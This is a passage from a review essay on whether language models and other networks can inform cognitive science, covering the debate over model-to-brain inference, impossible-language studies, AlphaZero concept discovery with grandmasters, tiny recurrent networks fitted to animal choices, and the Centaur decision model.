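| Check | What a real discovery should show | Result for the claim about names |
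|---|---|---|
| Random-weight baseline | The effect is much weaker in an untrained model | Fails: the match is nearly perfect in untrained models |
| Causal effect | Changing the concept changes the output as predicted | Passes almost every time |
| Held-out data | The effect survives changes that shouldn't matter | Passes with new texts, fails with new names |
| Replication | The effect appears in other models | Passes for every size tested |
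| A prediction that could have failed | A consequence of the claim turns out to be true | Fails: the match should be missing from models that can't do the task, but it isn't |

Someone who checked only for a causal effect and replication would have accepted the claim. The linear translation supports it better, because the match improved as the model learned the task. But the linear match was sometimes more accurate than the model, which suggests that the translation had learned part of the task. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear result but say they can't formally justify that preference.

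None of the five checks would reveal an overly broad label unless the held-out data include near misses. For claims about people, the prediction matters most. Lakretz and colleagues' number units led to two predictions about Italian readers. One turned out to be wrong, which shows that the experiment was a real test.

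## Does a finding about a model carry over to people?

Even if a mechanism passes all five checks, it has been shown only in a model. Whether such findings carry over to people was a main point of dispute when *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published Futrell and Mahowald's article and its 25 commentaries in 2026. The article calls such mechanisms "strong hypotheses" about the brain. Some commentators agreed, some thought the models were useful only as tools, and others saw no value in them for linguistics.

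### The argument from convergence

Futrell and Mahowald's main precedent comes from vision. In 1959, Hubel and Wiesel discovered that neurons early in the visual system respond to edges. In 1996, Olshausen and Field showed that a network develops similar edge detectors if it has to represent images accurately with only a few units active at a time. In 2014, Yamins and colleagues found that a network built purely to classify photographs also formed edge detectors in its early layers, and that its later layers corresponded to later stages of visual processing in the primate brain.

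Cao and Yamins explain such matches with the contravariance principle, which says that the harder a problem is, the fewer solutions it has. Sorting a list of numbers is easy, and programmers have invented scores of methods for it. Recognising objects is hard because a system has to be fast and reliable and cope with changes in the light, and few designs can do all of this. Learning a language also requires a system to do many things at once, such as store words, apply them in new contexts and keep up with speech. Futrell and Mahowald therefore expect brains and transformers to share parts of their solutions.

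They admit that the evidence is less clear for language than for vision, partly because language researchers can't use animals to get the detailed brain recordings that vision researchers rely on. The principle is also too general to identify which parts of a model the brain should share.

### Marr's three levels

The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which we can explain a system that processes information. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves and why. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps it uses. The implementation level concerns how physical parts, such as neurons or computer chips, carry out those steps.

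Two systems can match at the computational level and differ at the algorithmic one. For example, each number in the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8…) after the first two is the sum of the two before it. One program starts at the beginning and reaches the 20th number, 6,765, after 18 additions. Another works backwards. It calculates the 19th and 18th numbers separately, each from the two numbers before it, so it repeats many of the same calculations and needs 6,764 additions. Both programs give the same answer, but the second would take much longer.

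In *Are Language Models Models?*, Resnik (2026) argues that language models fail as models of human cognition at all three levels. He holds that a scientific model must make correct predictions and that its parts, and the relations between them, must also correspond to those of the real system. He gives several examples of different mechanisms that produce the same result, including the Fibonacci sequence.

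At the implementation level, Resnik thinks the mismatch between models and brains is obvious, because the research that led to today's models progressed by giving up on biological detail. At the computational level, he doubts that one elegant principle can explain language. Evolution adapts whatever is already there, so anyone who proposes such a principle still has to explain how many specialised parts of the brain carry it out in real time.

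Resnik's objection at the algorithmic level matters most for interpretability, since a mechanism discovered in a model would belong at that level. He thinks language is hard partly because it consists of very different subproblems, and that the comparison with object recognition therefore fails. Biology also has exceptions to convergence. Sharks and dolphins face similar problems in catching prey, but sharks sense electric fields and dolphins use echoes. Medical researchers study tumours in mice and influenza in ferrets because they already know that mice share cancer-related genetic pathways with people and that ferrets have similar lungs to ours, not because they assume animals will resemble people in the relevant way.

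Resnik then imagines two aliens who read almost everything ever written, become superb conversationalists within a year and let scientists probe their brains. He sees no reason to expect their brains to work like ours. He calls inferring human-like mechanisms from human-like fluency an "argument from amazingness".

Futrell and Mahowald reply that we would learn from the aliens even if their brains differed from ours. They say that dolphin scientists who could suddenly study sharks would have to reconsider what catching prey requires, and whether the two animals' mechanisms for doing it correspond at some more abstract level. Futrell and Mahowald also dispute that language divides so neatly, citing experiments in which people seem to process its different aspects together. They point to similarities between how transformers handle agreement and an existing theory of human sentence processing,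 in which readers retrieve earlier words from memory by their features.

The reply about sharks is persuasive, but it supports a weaker claim than the original one. Dolphin scientists could learn a lot from sharks, yet they would be wrong to treat electric sensing as a strong hypothesis about dolphins. A model's mechanism is a strong hypothesis about the brain only if the two systems have converged on it, and researchers have to check this for each mechanism. The experiment on nested sentences with Italian speakers was one such check, with mixed results.

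### Does training on strings limit what a model can represent?

*Large language models are not about natural language* (Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues, 2025) rejects the comparison with people altogether. It argues that human language is a system in the mind that builds hierarchical structures, which can contain structures of the same kind and determine what a sentence means, whereas language models analyse the probabilities of strings of words. The paper says this kind of analysis is nothing new, since the mathematician Andrei Markov published a probabilistic analysis of the vowels and consonants in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* in 1913.

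Futrell and Mahowald call this argument the "String Statistics Strawman". Children learn language from sound, they point out, but nobody concludes that children can represent only sound. Nor do probabilities rule out hierarchy. Consider a tiny grammar with two rules for noun phrases:

- "the" + noun (probability 0.7)
- noun phrase + "near" + noun phrase (probability 0.3)

If "keys" and "cabinet" are the only nouns and are equally likely, "the keys near the cabinet" has a probability of 0.3 × (0.7 × 0.5) × (0.7 × 0.5), or about 0.037. The grammar assigns probabilities to strings by building a tree, and its second rule can apply again inside its own output.

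That shows only what is possible. For evidence about real networks, Futrell and Mahowald cite a 2025 experiment by Ahuja and colleagues, who trained models on English-like text in which every verb was right next to its subject. The text fit equally well with the verb agreeing with its subject or with the nearest noun. The models still preferred "The key to the cabinets is on the table" to the version with "are". Together with the probes and interventions described earlier, this result makes it hard to argue that a system trained on strings can't represent hierarchy. But it doesn't show that a model's structures determine meaning in the way Bolhuis and colleagues require.

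In *Large language models have learned to use language*, Lupyan (2025) thinks critics are applying the wrong test. Some have faulted models for failing to draw a sentence's syntax tree according to minimalism, a version of Chomsky's theory. Lupyan's five-year-old can't do that either, but uses language very competently. If a model can pass for a person in conversation without conforming to minimalist syntax, Lupyan writes, then "so much the worse for minimalist syntax". This is a good argument about what we can fairly demand of a model, but competent use is evidence at the computational level, and Resnik's aliens would provide it too.

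### Impossible languages

In 2023, Chomsky and two co-authors raised another objection, arguing that language models learn real languages and languages no human could learn with equal ease. If so, a model's success with English wouldn't help explain why human languages have the form they do. Linguists call a language "impossible" if it breaks rules that they believe all human languages must follow, for example by using a count of other words to decide where a word goes.

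Kallini and colleagues tested this claim in 2024. They trained models with GPT-2's design on English text and on altered versions of it. One alteration rearranged the words by a fixed but extremely complicated rule, and another added an agreement marker exactly four word-pieces away from the verb. Futrell and Mahowald, who worked on the study, report that the models consistently learned real English faster.

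Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, object that only two of the altered languages were much harder, and for uninteresting reasons. One shuffled the words at random, which left no word order to learn. The other used a different fixed order for each sentence length, so the model had to learn each order separately. For instance, five-word sentences might always follow the order 3-1-5-2-4 and six-word sentences 2-6-1-4-3-5. According to Bowers and Mitchell, the models learned several other impossible languages almost as easily as English, and models in other studies had no trouble with partly or fully reversed text.

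Futrell and Mahowald respond that every impossible language tested was harder than English. Both descriptions can be true, because a difference can be consistent but small. The two pairs disagree about what a small difference means. Futrell and Mahowald think it shows that models have learning preferences that suit human language. One is for information locality, the tendency of words that predict each other to be close together. For example, boxes are often brown, and we say "big brown box" rather than "brown big box". Bowers and Mitchell think an adequate model of human learning shouldn't succeed with impossible languages at all.

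Their standard assumes that people can't learn these languages, but there is little evidence for that. Futrell and Mahowald discuss two of the most relevant studies. In 1993, Smith and colleagues taught invented languages to a man who was exceptionally good at learning languages. He seems to have learned an impossible word order and an impossible agreement rule, but not a rule that involved counting words. In 2003, Musso and colleagues taught German speakers real rules of Italian and Japanese as well as impossible ones, such as placing a negative marker after the third unit of the sentence. The participants learned both kinds equally accurately.

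Bolhuis and colleagues also cite the second study, but for its brain scans. Only the real rules engaged a network that includes Broca's area, a region important for language. People may therefore process impossible rules differently from real ones, even when they learn both equally well. Futrell and Mahowald suggest the difference might only reflect a lack of practice with impossible rules. A decisive experiment would involve raising children with an impossible language, which would be unethical.

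That is one reason Kallini and Potts (2026), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages*, want to use models instead. They propose changing the design of models until the models separate possible from impossible languages more sharply, then asking what the successful changes might correspond to in people. For example, limiting a model's nearly perfect memory for earlier words might strengthen its preference for locality.

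Work published in 2026 hasn't settled the dispute. Kallini and Potts count a study by Xu and colleagues as support for their position and describe one by Ziv and colleagues as more mixed. But Xu and colleagues tested languages that were implausible rather than impossible. Bowers and Mitchell point out that Xu and colleagues warned in an earlier version of the study that errors in the altered texts might explain some or all of its results. The linguist Tim Hunter observed in 2025 that the original experiment doesn't compare impossible languages with ones whose rules depend on phrases. The main claim is that human grammar works with phrases and not with word counts, so the pairs of languages Hunter designed for this comparison would be a better test.

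### Data, development and English

Models still need far more language than children do, though counting words can exaggerate the gap. In *Rich data drive generalization* (2026), Lampinen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, mentions a standard training collection in which one 61-word sentence appears more than 60,000 times. The repetitions add about 3.5 million words to the total, almost a year of a child's language experience, but only 61 words of new content. Lampinen suggests that children learn from less language partly because their experience is varied and includes sights, gestures and tones of voice.

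Another common explanation for why children need less data than language models is that children have innate grammatical knowledge. Futrell and Mahowald point out that when researchers built syntax trees into networks, the networks needed somewhat less data but still far more than a child. Something else may therefore explain the difference.

Children also learn words in a different order from models. *Beyond the data gap* (McDermott-Hinman and Feiman, 2026) explains that children begin mainly with names for objects, add verbs and adjectives later, and learn words like "of" and "the" last. Early in training, models mostly produce the most frequent items, such as "the", full stops and commas. Children can go beyond the language they receive. At a school for deaf children in Nicaragua, pupils created a new sign language, and each group of younger pupils added grammar absent from the older pupils'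 signing. McDermott-Hinman and Feiman doubt that a system trained to reproduce the patterns in its input would do the same.

In *LLMs are not children*, Lidz and Howitt (2026) say they think the shared mechanism that Boguraev and colleagues found for filler-gap dependencies depends on how similar the constructions in that study look. People obey the same limits on where a filler can come from in many constructions, including ones that look different. In a 2024 experiment, Howitt and colleagues gave a model extra training on clefts such as "It was syntax that the humans needed". The model then obeyed the limits in clefts but stopped obeying them in sentences such as "Syntax is easy for the engineers to ignore". If Lidz and Howitt are right, a direction in a model could match a linguist's category in seven constructions but not in an eighth.

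Most of the evidence also comes from English. *Linguistics should not stop worrying about languages other than English* (Ármannsson, Nowenstein and Sigurðsson, 2026) tested a common pattern of gender agreement in Icelandic. Native speakers accepted 99% of the grammatical sentences and 0.3% of the ungrammatical ones. The best model, from 2024, was right 57% of the time, and almost all the others did worse than chance. Children seem to master the pattern after hearing no more than 20 million words, whereas the largest collection of Icelandic text online has about 2.6 billion.

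Futrell and Mahowald accept many of these criticisms but warn against assuming that today's models are the best possible. They also think it would be very surprising if general-purpose networks could learn English but not other languages, given that children learn all languages at about the same pace. This reasonably supports the claim that such networks can learn human language in principle. It doesn't show that a particular mechanism found in an English model also exists for other languages, so researchers would have to look for it there.

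### Tools, mechanisms and real patterns

Resnik doesn't want linguists to abandon language models. A model doesn't have to work like a mind for researchers to use it to generate plausible continuations of a sentence, for example, or to estimate word probabilities for a theory of memory in reading. For studying the steps the mind takes, Nair and Phillips point to alternatives. One is a recent model based on predictive coding, a theory of how the brain compares its expectations with its input. The model predicts reading data about as well as language models of similar size, and its internal quantities are easier to relate to mental processes.

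Millière has higher hopes for interpretability. In a passage of his commentary that Futrell and Mahowald quote, he looks forward to testing "which algorithms statistical learners converge on" when they solve linguistic tasks. He thinks Futrell and Mahowald may undersell what this research could contribute. They share his enthusiasm but expect less tidy answers, since neither brains nor networks are likely to implement a textbook algorithm exactly.

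If no part of a brain or a model corresponds neatly to grammatical categories, what are they? Futrell and Mahowald borrow an answer from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who calls a pattern real if it lets us predict something from much less information. For example, the decimal expansion of 3227/555 is 5.8144144144…, with 144 repeating forever. Anyone who notices this can work out that the millionth decimal digit is 4 without calculating the ones before it.

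Dennett imagined aliens who could predict every human movement from atomic physics but had no idea that people have beliefs and desires. They would know where someone's atoms were going but would miss the much simpler explanation that the person wanted coffee. In the same way, "subject" is a real pattern if it helps us predict which form a verb will take, however messy the underlying process is. The same description can then be true of a person and a model that work quite differently.

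Nefdt and Ladyman suspect that Futrell and Mahowald's account gets Dennett's idea backwards. A standard illustration of the idea is the Game of Life, in which simple rules for switching squares on a grid on and off produce complicated patterns. Futrell and Mahowald instead describe a simple pattern with a complicated process underneath. They answer that beliefs are like this too. Most people believe that the moon isn't made of cheese without ever having thought about it, so probably nothing in the brain consistently corresponds to each belief.

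In *You can't be neutral on a moving train* (2026), Heinz and Rawski dismiss as a truism the conclusion that linguistic structure is real. They also complain that language models "have not yet discovered virtually any new phenomena". Their criticism is partly justified, since most of the grammatical findings so far are of categories that linguists already had.

### Evidence that would count, and claims that survive

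The sceptics want different things. Resnik's examples of mice and ferrets imply that he would want independent evidence of shared mechanisms before anyone treats a language model as a stand-in for a person. Bowers and Mitchell's criticisms suggest that they would want a model that learns from about as much language as an infant does and struggles with impossible languages. Lidz and Howitt want an explanation of how a child's knowledge grows step by step. Bolhuis and colleagues believe that models can never resemble human language in their "current probabilistic form", so no experiment on today's models is likely to persuade them.

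Futrell and Mahowald look for representations in models that resemble those proposed for people, and for predictions about people that prove correct. They add that it would be informative if models could not learn some structures from the amount of data a person gets.

Some conclusions don't depend on who is right. Language models are a counterexample to the view that grammar can't be learned without built-in categories, however strange their internal workings. Ambridge (2026), a child language researcher who would uninvent language models if he could, accepts this in *Mutually assured disruption*. The models' success also undermines an older assumption about learning in general, that a learner free to consider too many hypotheses will memorise its examples and fail on new ones. Very large networks can memorise their training data, yet they often generalise better than more restricted ones.

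| Kind of claim | Example | If the sceptics are right |
|---|---|---|
| What is possible for some learner | A network without built-in grammar can learn agreement from text | Survives, but doesn't show that a child could do the same with a child's experience |
| What language contains | Text carries information about which words people find pleasant | Survives |
| Use as a tool | A model's word probabilities help to predict reading times | Survives, as long as researchers check the predictions against readers |
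| A prediction tested on people | Readers miss more errors on the inner verb of a nested sentence | Survives, because the evidence comes from the readers |
| A direct inference from model to brain | The brain has separate long-range and short-range units for number because a network does | Fails without separate evidence from the brain |

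## Has anyone extracted knowledge from a model that experts did not have?

Nearly every concept described so far was one that linguists or psychologists already had. The most ambitious attempt to find one that experts lacked comes from chess. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched a chess program's activations for ideas missing from human games, then tried to teach these ideas to four of the world's best players. All four got better at finding the program's moves, but there was no control group, so it is hard to tell what they had learned. (An early version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, appeared in 2023.)

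AlphaZero is a game-playing program, not a language model. Google DeepMind trained it by having it play against itself, without showing it any human games. Its neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure uses these outputs to explore possible continuations, and AlphaZero chooses its move from the results.

### What people know and what the machine knows

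Schut and colleagues write H for human knowledge of chess and M for machine knowledge of it. M∩H is the knowledge common to both, H−M is found only in people, and M−H is found only in the machine. One example they give of M−H is from Go, where the program AlphaGo played move 37 in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised Lee and the commentators, and players still discuss it.

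Most interpretability research studies knowledge that models share with people. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) used probes to look for human chess concepts in AlphaZero and found many of them. This was impressive because AlphaZero had learned nothing from people, but experts already knew these concepts.

Some evidence suggests that strong chess networks move away from human concepts in their deeper layers. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but in deeper layers this fell to 50–65%. They describe the deeper representations as "alien", but the fall in accuracy doesn't show that new concepts have replaced the human ones. The network may drop information that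 is no longer useful for choosing a move.

### From a preferred line of play to a concept

To find positions that might involve something new, Schut and colleagues compared two versions of AlphaZero from late in its training. The versions differed by 75 points on the Elo scale, the standard measure of chess strength, so the stronger one should score about 61% against the other. They kept the positions in which the two versions chose different moves.

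For each position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and a line that it considered worse. They assumed that the network represents the reason for this preference as a direction in its activations. If v is that direction, and z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations for the better and worse lines after t moves, then at every step

v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ

Many directions can satisfy these conditions. The researchers chose the one whose numbers have the smallest sum when minus signs are ignored, which tends to make most of them zero. As written, the conditions also allow a list made up entirely of zeros, so this invented example requires a gap of at least 1 between the two lines:

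| | Better line | Worse line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one move | (3, 1, 4) | (2, 1, 2) | (1, 0, 2) |
| After two moves | (2, 5, 3) | (2, 2, 1) | (0, 3, 2) |

The list (1, ⅓, 0) produces a gap of 1 after each move, and its numbers sum to 1.33. The list (0, 0, 0.5) also produces a gap of 1 after each move, but its numbers sum to only 0.5, so the method would select it. The real layers had 16,384 numbers. The researchers narrowed the possibilities further by adding worse lines that branched off after the first or second move. When a plan worked by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the inequality.

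They then looked for other positions that met the same conditions with the same v. They used these positions as puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the solution.

### Is the concept teachable, and is it new?

Most directions found this way are useless, because they apply to a single position or represent something familiar. Schut and colleagues filtered them in two steps. They first tried to teach each concept to a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in less than 20% of the concept's puzzles. They trained it on some of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts.

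Training on a concept's puzzles improved the weaker network much more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. In 50 passes through a small set of puzzles, the weaker network made progress that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps. However, training on the puzzles also worked better when the network was tested on random positions. Part of the puzzles' advantage may therefore be that they are more instructive whichever concept they illustrate.

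To filter for novelty, the researchers compared AlphaZero's games with games between grandmasters. They ran positions from both through AlphaZero's network and counted how many independent directions the activations covered. In the last layer of the main part of the network, the activations covered 8,269 directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. The researchers then tested whether they could rebuild each concept more accurately from the main directions in AlphaZero's games or from those in the human games.

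Suppose a concept is (1, 2), the main direction in human games is (1, 0) and the main direction in AlphaZero's games is (0.6, 0.8). The closest multiple of the human direction is (1, 0), which misses the concept by 2. The closest multiple of AlphaZero's direction is (1.32, 1.76), which misses by 0.4. The concept's novelty score is the difference, 2 − 0.4 = 1.6. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if this score was positive for every number of directions they tried, which removed another 27.1%. About 17 of every 1,000 concepts would pass both filters.

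This filter measures what people have played, which can differ from what they know. A grandmaster might understand an idea but rarely have a reason to use it.

### A retreat and a provoked pawn

In one of the puzzles, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack Black's poorly protected king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn with a rook, written Rxh5. AlphaZero instead plays Qc1, retreating the queen to White's back row so that White's pieces can regroup on the other side of the board. The plan seems wrong because it takes pressure off Black's king and gives Black time to prepare a defence. According to AlphaZero's analysis, though, no other plan keeps White's advantage.

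Schut and colleagues describe the concept behind this puzzle as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", but warn that any such label oversimplifies it. In a puzzle for a different concept, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, provoking Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreats the bishop to e3. The resulting position differs from the grandmaster's only in the placement of that pawn. In AlphaZero's main line, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which leaves White better if the pawn is on h6 and lost if it is not.

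### Four grandmasters

The four players were all current or former world champions. Each player first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept or what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

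| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Each player had different concepts, 13 in total. Performance rose on eight of them, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. That standard error looks too small, because with eight rises, two falls and a net gain of 11 puzzles, it must be at least 0.3 if we treat the 13 concepts as independent. The gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still encouraging but much less decisive.

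The players called the ideas in the puzzles "clever" and "very nice", and said that some of the moves were "something new". One grandmaster summarised a plan in detail and described its key pawn advance as "not natural". These comments suggest that the players understood the solutions once they had seen them but wouldn't normally have looked for such moves.

Schut and colleagues describe no control group of players who studied other positions for the same length of time. They acknowledge that the lessons may have primed the players to look for complex, counterintuitive moves in general, though they think players at this level are less susceptible because they look for such moves all the time. The weaker network's training did include a comparison with random positions. In a similar comparison for people, some players would study puzzles chosen from AlphaZero's games without using any concept.

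It would also show whether the activations were necessary. The grandmasters saw only positions and good moves, not the concept vectors or descriptions of them, and players have learned from chess programs this way for years. The vectors only determined which positions were grouped together, so the case for looking inside AlphaZero depends on whether that grouping helped the grandmasters learn.

The chess study comes close to this report's standard for a new concept. The players' low initial scores and their comments suggest that they lacked some knowledge, and their later scores suggest that they learned some of it. But nobody can yet say what the concepts are. Schut and colleagues write that it may not be clear what two puzzles for the same concept have in common. They found connections between one concept and the familiar ideas of controlling space and recapturing pieces, which help describe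 the concept but don't define it.

Chess suits this kind of study unusually well. Centuries of games and books show fairly clearly what people know. Elo ratings show that programs are stronger than people, and a strong program can check whether a surprising move works. Experts are also used to learning from puzzles, so the researchers could teach a concept without having a word for it. Schut and colleagues note that a concept's usefulness is much harder to verify at the frontiers of science and medicine.

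### Small networks that predict choices

Cognitive scientists can also learn from a network that predicts people's choices more accurately than any existing theory, even if it is no better than people at the task. Such a network must have picked up some regularity that the theories miss, but identifying that regularity is difficult.

*Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) made this easier by using networks with as few as one to four units. The networks are recurrent, meaning they carry information from one choice to the next. The researchers fitted a separate network to the choices of each animal or person in six reward-learning tasks. In one task, a monkey repeatedly chooses between two options, one that pays off 70% of the time and one that pays off 30%, until the odds switch without warning.

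These networks predicted animals' choices more accurately than over 30 classical models did. The classical models included versions of the two main families: reinforcement learning models, which keep a running value for each option, and Bayesian models, which calculate how likely each option is to be the better one at that moment. Networks with one or two units are more flexible because they have roughly 40 to 80 adjustable parameters, compared with 2 to 10 in a classical model. Ji-An and colleagues therefore compared all the models on choices left out of the fitting.

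A network with a single unit has only one number as its memory, and that number determines how strongly the animal prefers one option. The researchers could plot how this preference changes after each combination of choice and outcome, then compare the plot with the recognisable shapes that classical models produce. One monkey's plot mostly resembled that of a reinforcement learning model, but its lines were curved where the standard model's are straight. The monkey's learning speed apparently depended on how strong its preference already was.

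Networks with two units revealed a more surprising pattern. In standard reinforcement learning, the value V of the chosen option changes after a reward r according to

new V = V + α(r − V)

where α is the learning rate. With no reward, r is 0, so the value moves towards zero. In the network fitted to a monkey's choices, the value of an unrewarded option instead moved towards the value of the other option.

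The difference can change the monkey's next choice. Suppose the monkey values option A at 0.8 and option B at 0.6, chooses A and gets nothing. If α is 0.5, the standard rule lowers A's value to 0.4, and the monkey now prefers B. If A's value instead moves halfway towards B's, it becomes 0.7, and the monkey still prefers A, but less strongly than before.

Ji-An and colleagues added this rule to a reinforcement-learning model. The new model predicted the monkeys' choices better than versions in which values fade towards zero, and almost as well as the two-unit network. The researchers had turned what they found in the network into an equation that other scientists can use and test without it.

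They found another overlooked pattern in rats and mice. In the two-stage task, each of two actions usually leads to its own place but occasionally leads to the other one. Suppose an animal chooses action 1, ends up in the place that action 2 usually leads to, and finds a reward there. A simple learner would repeat action 1 because a reward followed it, while a learner that uses the task's structure would switch to action 2. In the fitted networks, such rewards pushed the animals towards having no preference between the actions. Animals that showed this effect more strongly also did better at the task (correlation 0.62).

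People were harder to model. Each of the three tasks had about 900 to 2,000 participants, but each person made only 150 to 200 choices, too few to train a network on. The researchers therefore trained a large network on everyone's choices, then trained a small one for each person to imitate the large network's predictions for that person. The small networks did best with 5 to 20 units, too many to interpret from a simple plot, so the researchers summarised their behaviour with a regression. In one task, for example, a reward sometimes lowered the value of the options that a person hadn't chosen. Adding such effects to classical models improved their predictions for people too.

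This discovery clearly depended on examining the networks' internals, because no one could have learned from predictive accuracy alone that values drift towards the alternative. The researchers also avoided the problem of generalizing from a model to people, because they fitted each network to the individual it was supposed to explain. However, all the data came from earlier experiments, so the new rules have yet to predict the result of a new experiment. Some of the improvements in prediction were small, and Ji-An and colleagues say that several of the patterns reflect established principles of learning.

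### Centaur and a theory of decisions

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, instead used a very large network. They started with Meta's Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and trained it further on text versions of 160 psychology experiments, which contained more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. The resulting model, Centaur, predicts a participant's next choice from the instructions and the participant's choices so far.

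For participants it had not been trained on, Centaur's average surprisal, using natural logarithms, was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for specialised cognitive models and 0.58 for the original Llama. So Centaur typically gave the option people chose a probability of about 64%, compared with about 57% for the specialised models and 56% for Llama. Centaur outperformed the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers had a specialised model to compare.

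Binz and colleagues then used Centaur to improve a theory. In one experiment, people chose between two products that four experts had each rated positively or negatively. Some experts were more reliable than others. The researchers first asked DeepSeek-R1, another language model, to explain people's choices. Its explanation was that people count the positive ratings and consult the most reliable expert only if there is a tie. Both parts of this strategy were well known, but as far as the researchers knew, nobody had considered combining them.

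The researchers compared theories using the Akaike information criterion, a score that is lower for more accurate predictions and higher for extra parameters, so a lower score is better. The combined strategy scored 181.7, better than the three theories from the original experiment, but Centaur scored 72.5. People's choices were evidently more predictable than the strategy implied. The researchers then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the strategy predicted badly. In all of these, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert favoured it.

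Suppose the most reliable expert likes only product A, and the next two like only product B:

| How people weigh the experts | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| Count all ratings equally (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| Favour reliable experts (1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125) | 1 | 0.75 |
| Average of the two | 1 | 1.375 |

Since there is no tie, the combined strategy uses only the first row and strongly favours B. If people instead blend the two ways of judging, B's lead shrinks from 1 to 0.375, so they should choose A more often. Binz and colleagues replaced the either-or rule with such a weighted average. The new theory scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur, and is still understandable to people.

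They interpret this as evidence that people combine simple rules rather than taking a weighted sum of the experts' ratings. But an average like the one in the table is also a weighted sum, with weights of 1, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625. The theory they rejected used fixed weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The better fit may mainly show that people give the most reliable expert more weight than that theory allowed.

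For this result, the researchers used only Centaur's predictions, both to measure how predictable people are and to find where the theory failed. A person still had to look at those failures and spot the pattern. Binz and colleagues compared Centaur's activations with brain scans in a separate analysis, but they leave searching its internals for hypotheses about people to future work. They suggest sparse autoencoders as one way to do this.

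### Is Centaur a model of the mind?

Critics have mostly disputed what Centaur's accuracy means. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes predicting someone's next choice from behaving like that person. Suppose a participant changes options three times in 100 choices. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right about 97% of the time, but if it is used to generate choices, it will never switch.

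They let Centaur make its own choices in three tasks. In one, the better of two options became the worse one halfway through. Centaur often adapted only weakly, and in some runs it kept choosing the original option. The untrained Llama predicted choices less accurately but adapted more naturally. In another task, people explore more when they have several choices left, because they can use what they learn. Centaur did not show this effect, even though the task was in its training data. Binz and colleagues had simulated the same task and found that Centaur's scores and its tendency to explore resembled people's, so whether Centaur behaves like people depends partly on which aspect of behaviour researchers measure.

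Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur's predictions depend on the task description. They used the four tasks on which it fitted people's behaviour best. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four when they removed the instructions or replaced them with an order to always answer "J", which it should have obeyed if it followed instructions. Given only the list of past choices, it beat them on two of the four. It did best with the full text, so it does use the context, but Liu and Ding conclude that it relies heavily on statistical patterns in people's responses, such as a tendency to repeat choices.

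Other critics object to treating prediction as explanation. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that researchers should judge such a system by its mechanisms as well as its outputs. *Centaur: A model without a theory* considers the collection of experiments valuable but is sceptical of the model. Jeffery Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*.

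These objections weaken Centaur as a model of the mind more than they weaken the improved theory of decisions. The theory should be judged by how well it predicts people's choices, regardless of how Centaur predicts them. The main danger is that Centaur might predict some choices from a participant's habits, and researchers would then look in the product ratings for an explanation that isn't there. That doesn't seem to have happened here, since a theory based on the ratings eventually matched Centaur's accuracy.

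Using Centaur in place of participants is riskier, because a theory could describe Centaur's quirks. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) tested this approach. AI agents based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro developed theories from experiments on Centaur, with 25 simulated participants in each. The researchers then evaluated the theories on ten human experiments not used to develop them, and concluded that such theories can generalise to people. This is a better test than the original case study, but it also used only Centaur's responses.

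### What made extraction possible

The three cases differ in how much they depended on a model's internals and in what experts gained:

| | AlphaZero | Tiny networks | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model does better | Plays chess better than the best players | Predicts choices better than classical theories | Predicts choices better than classical theories |
| What researchers used | Activations, search results and moves | The complete internal dynamics | Predictions |
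| Form of the new knowledge | Sets of puzzles | Rules that fit into an equation | A revised equation |
| How they checked it | Players solved new puzzles | The rules improved predictions of existing choices | The theory matched Centaur on existing choices |
| Main weakness | No control group | No new experiment | May only revise the experts' weights |

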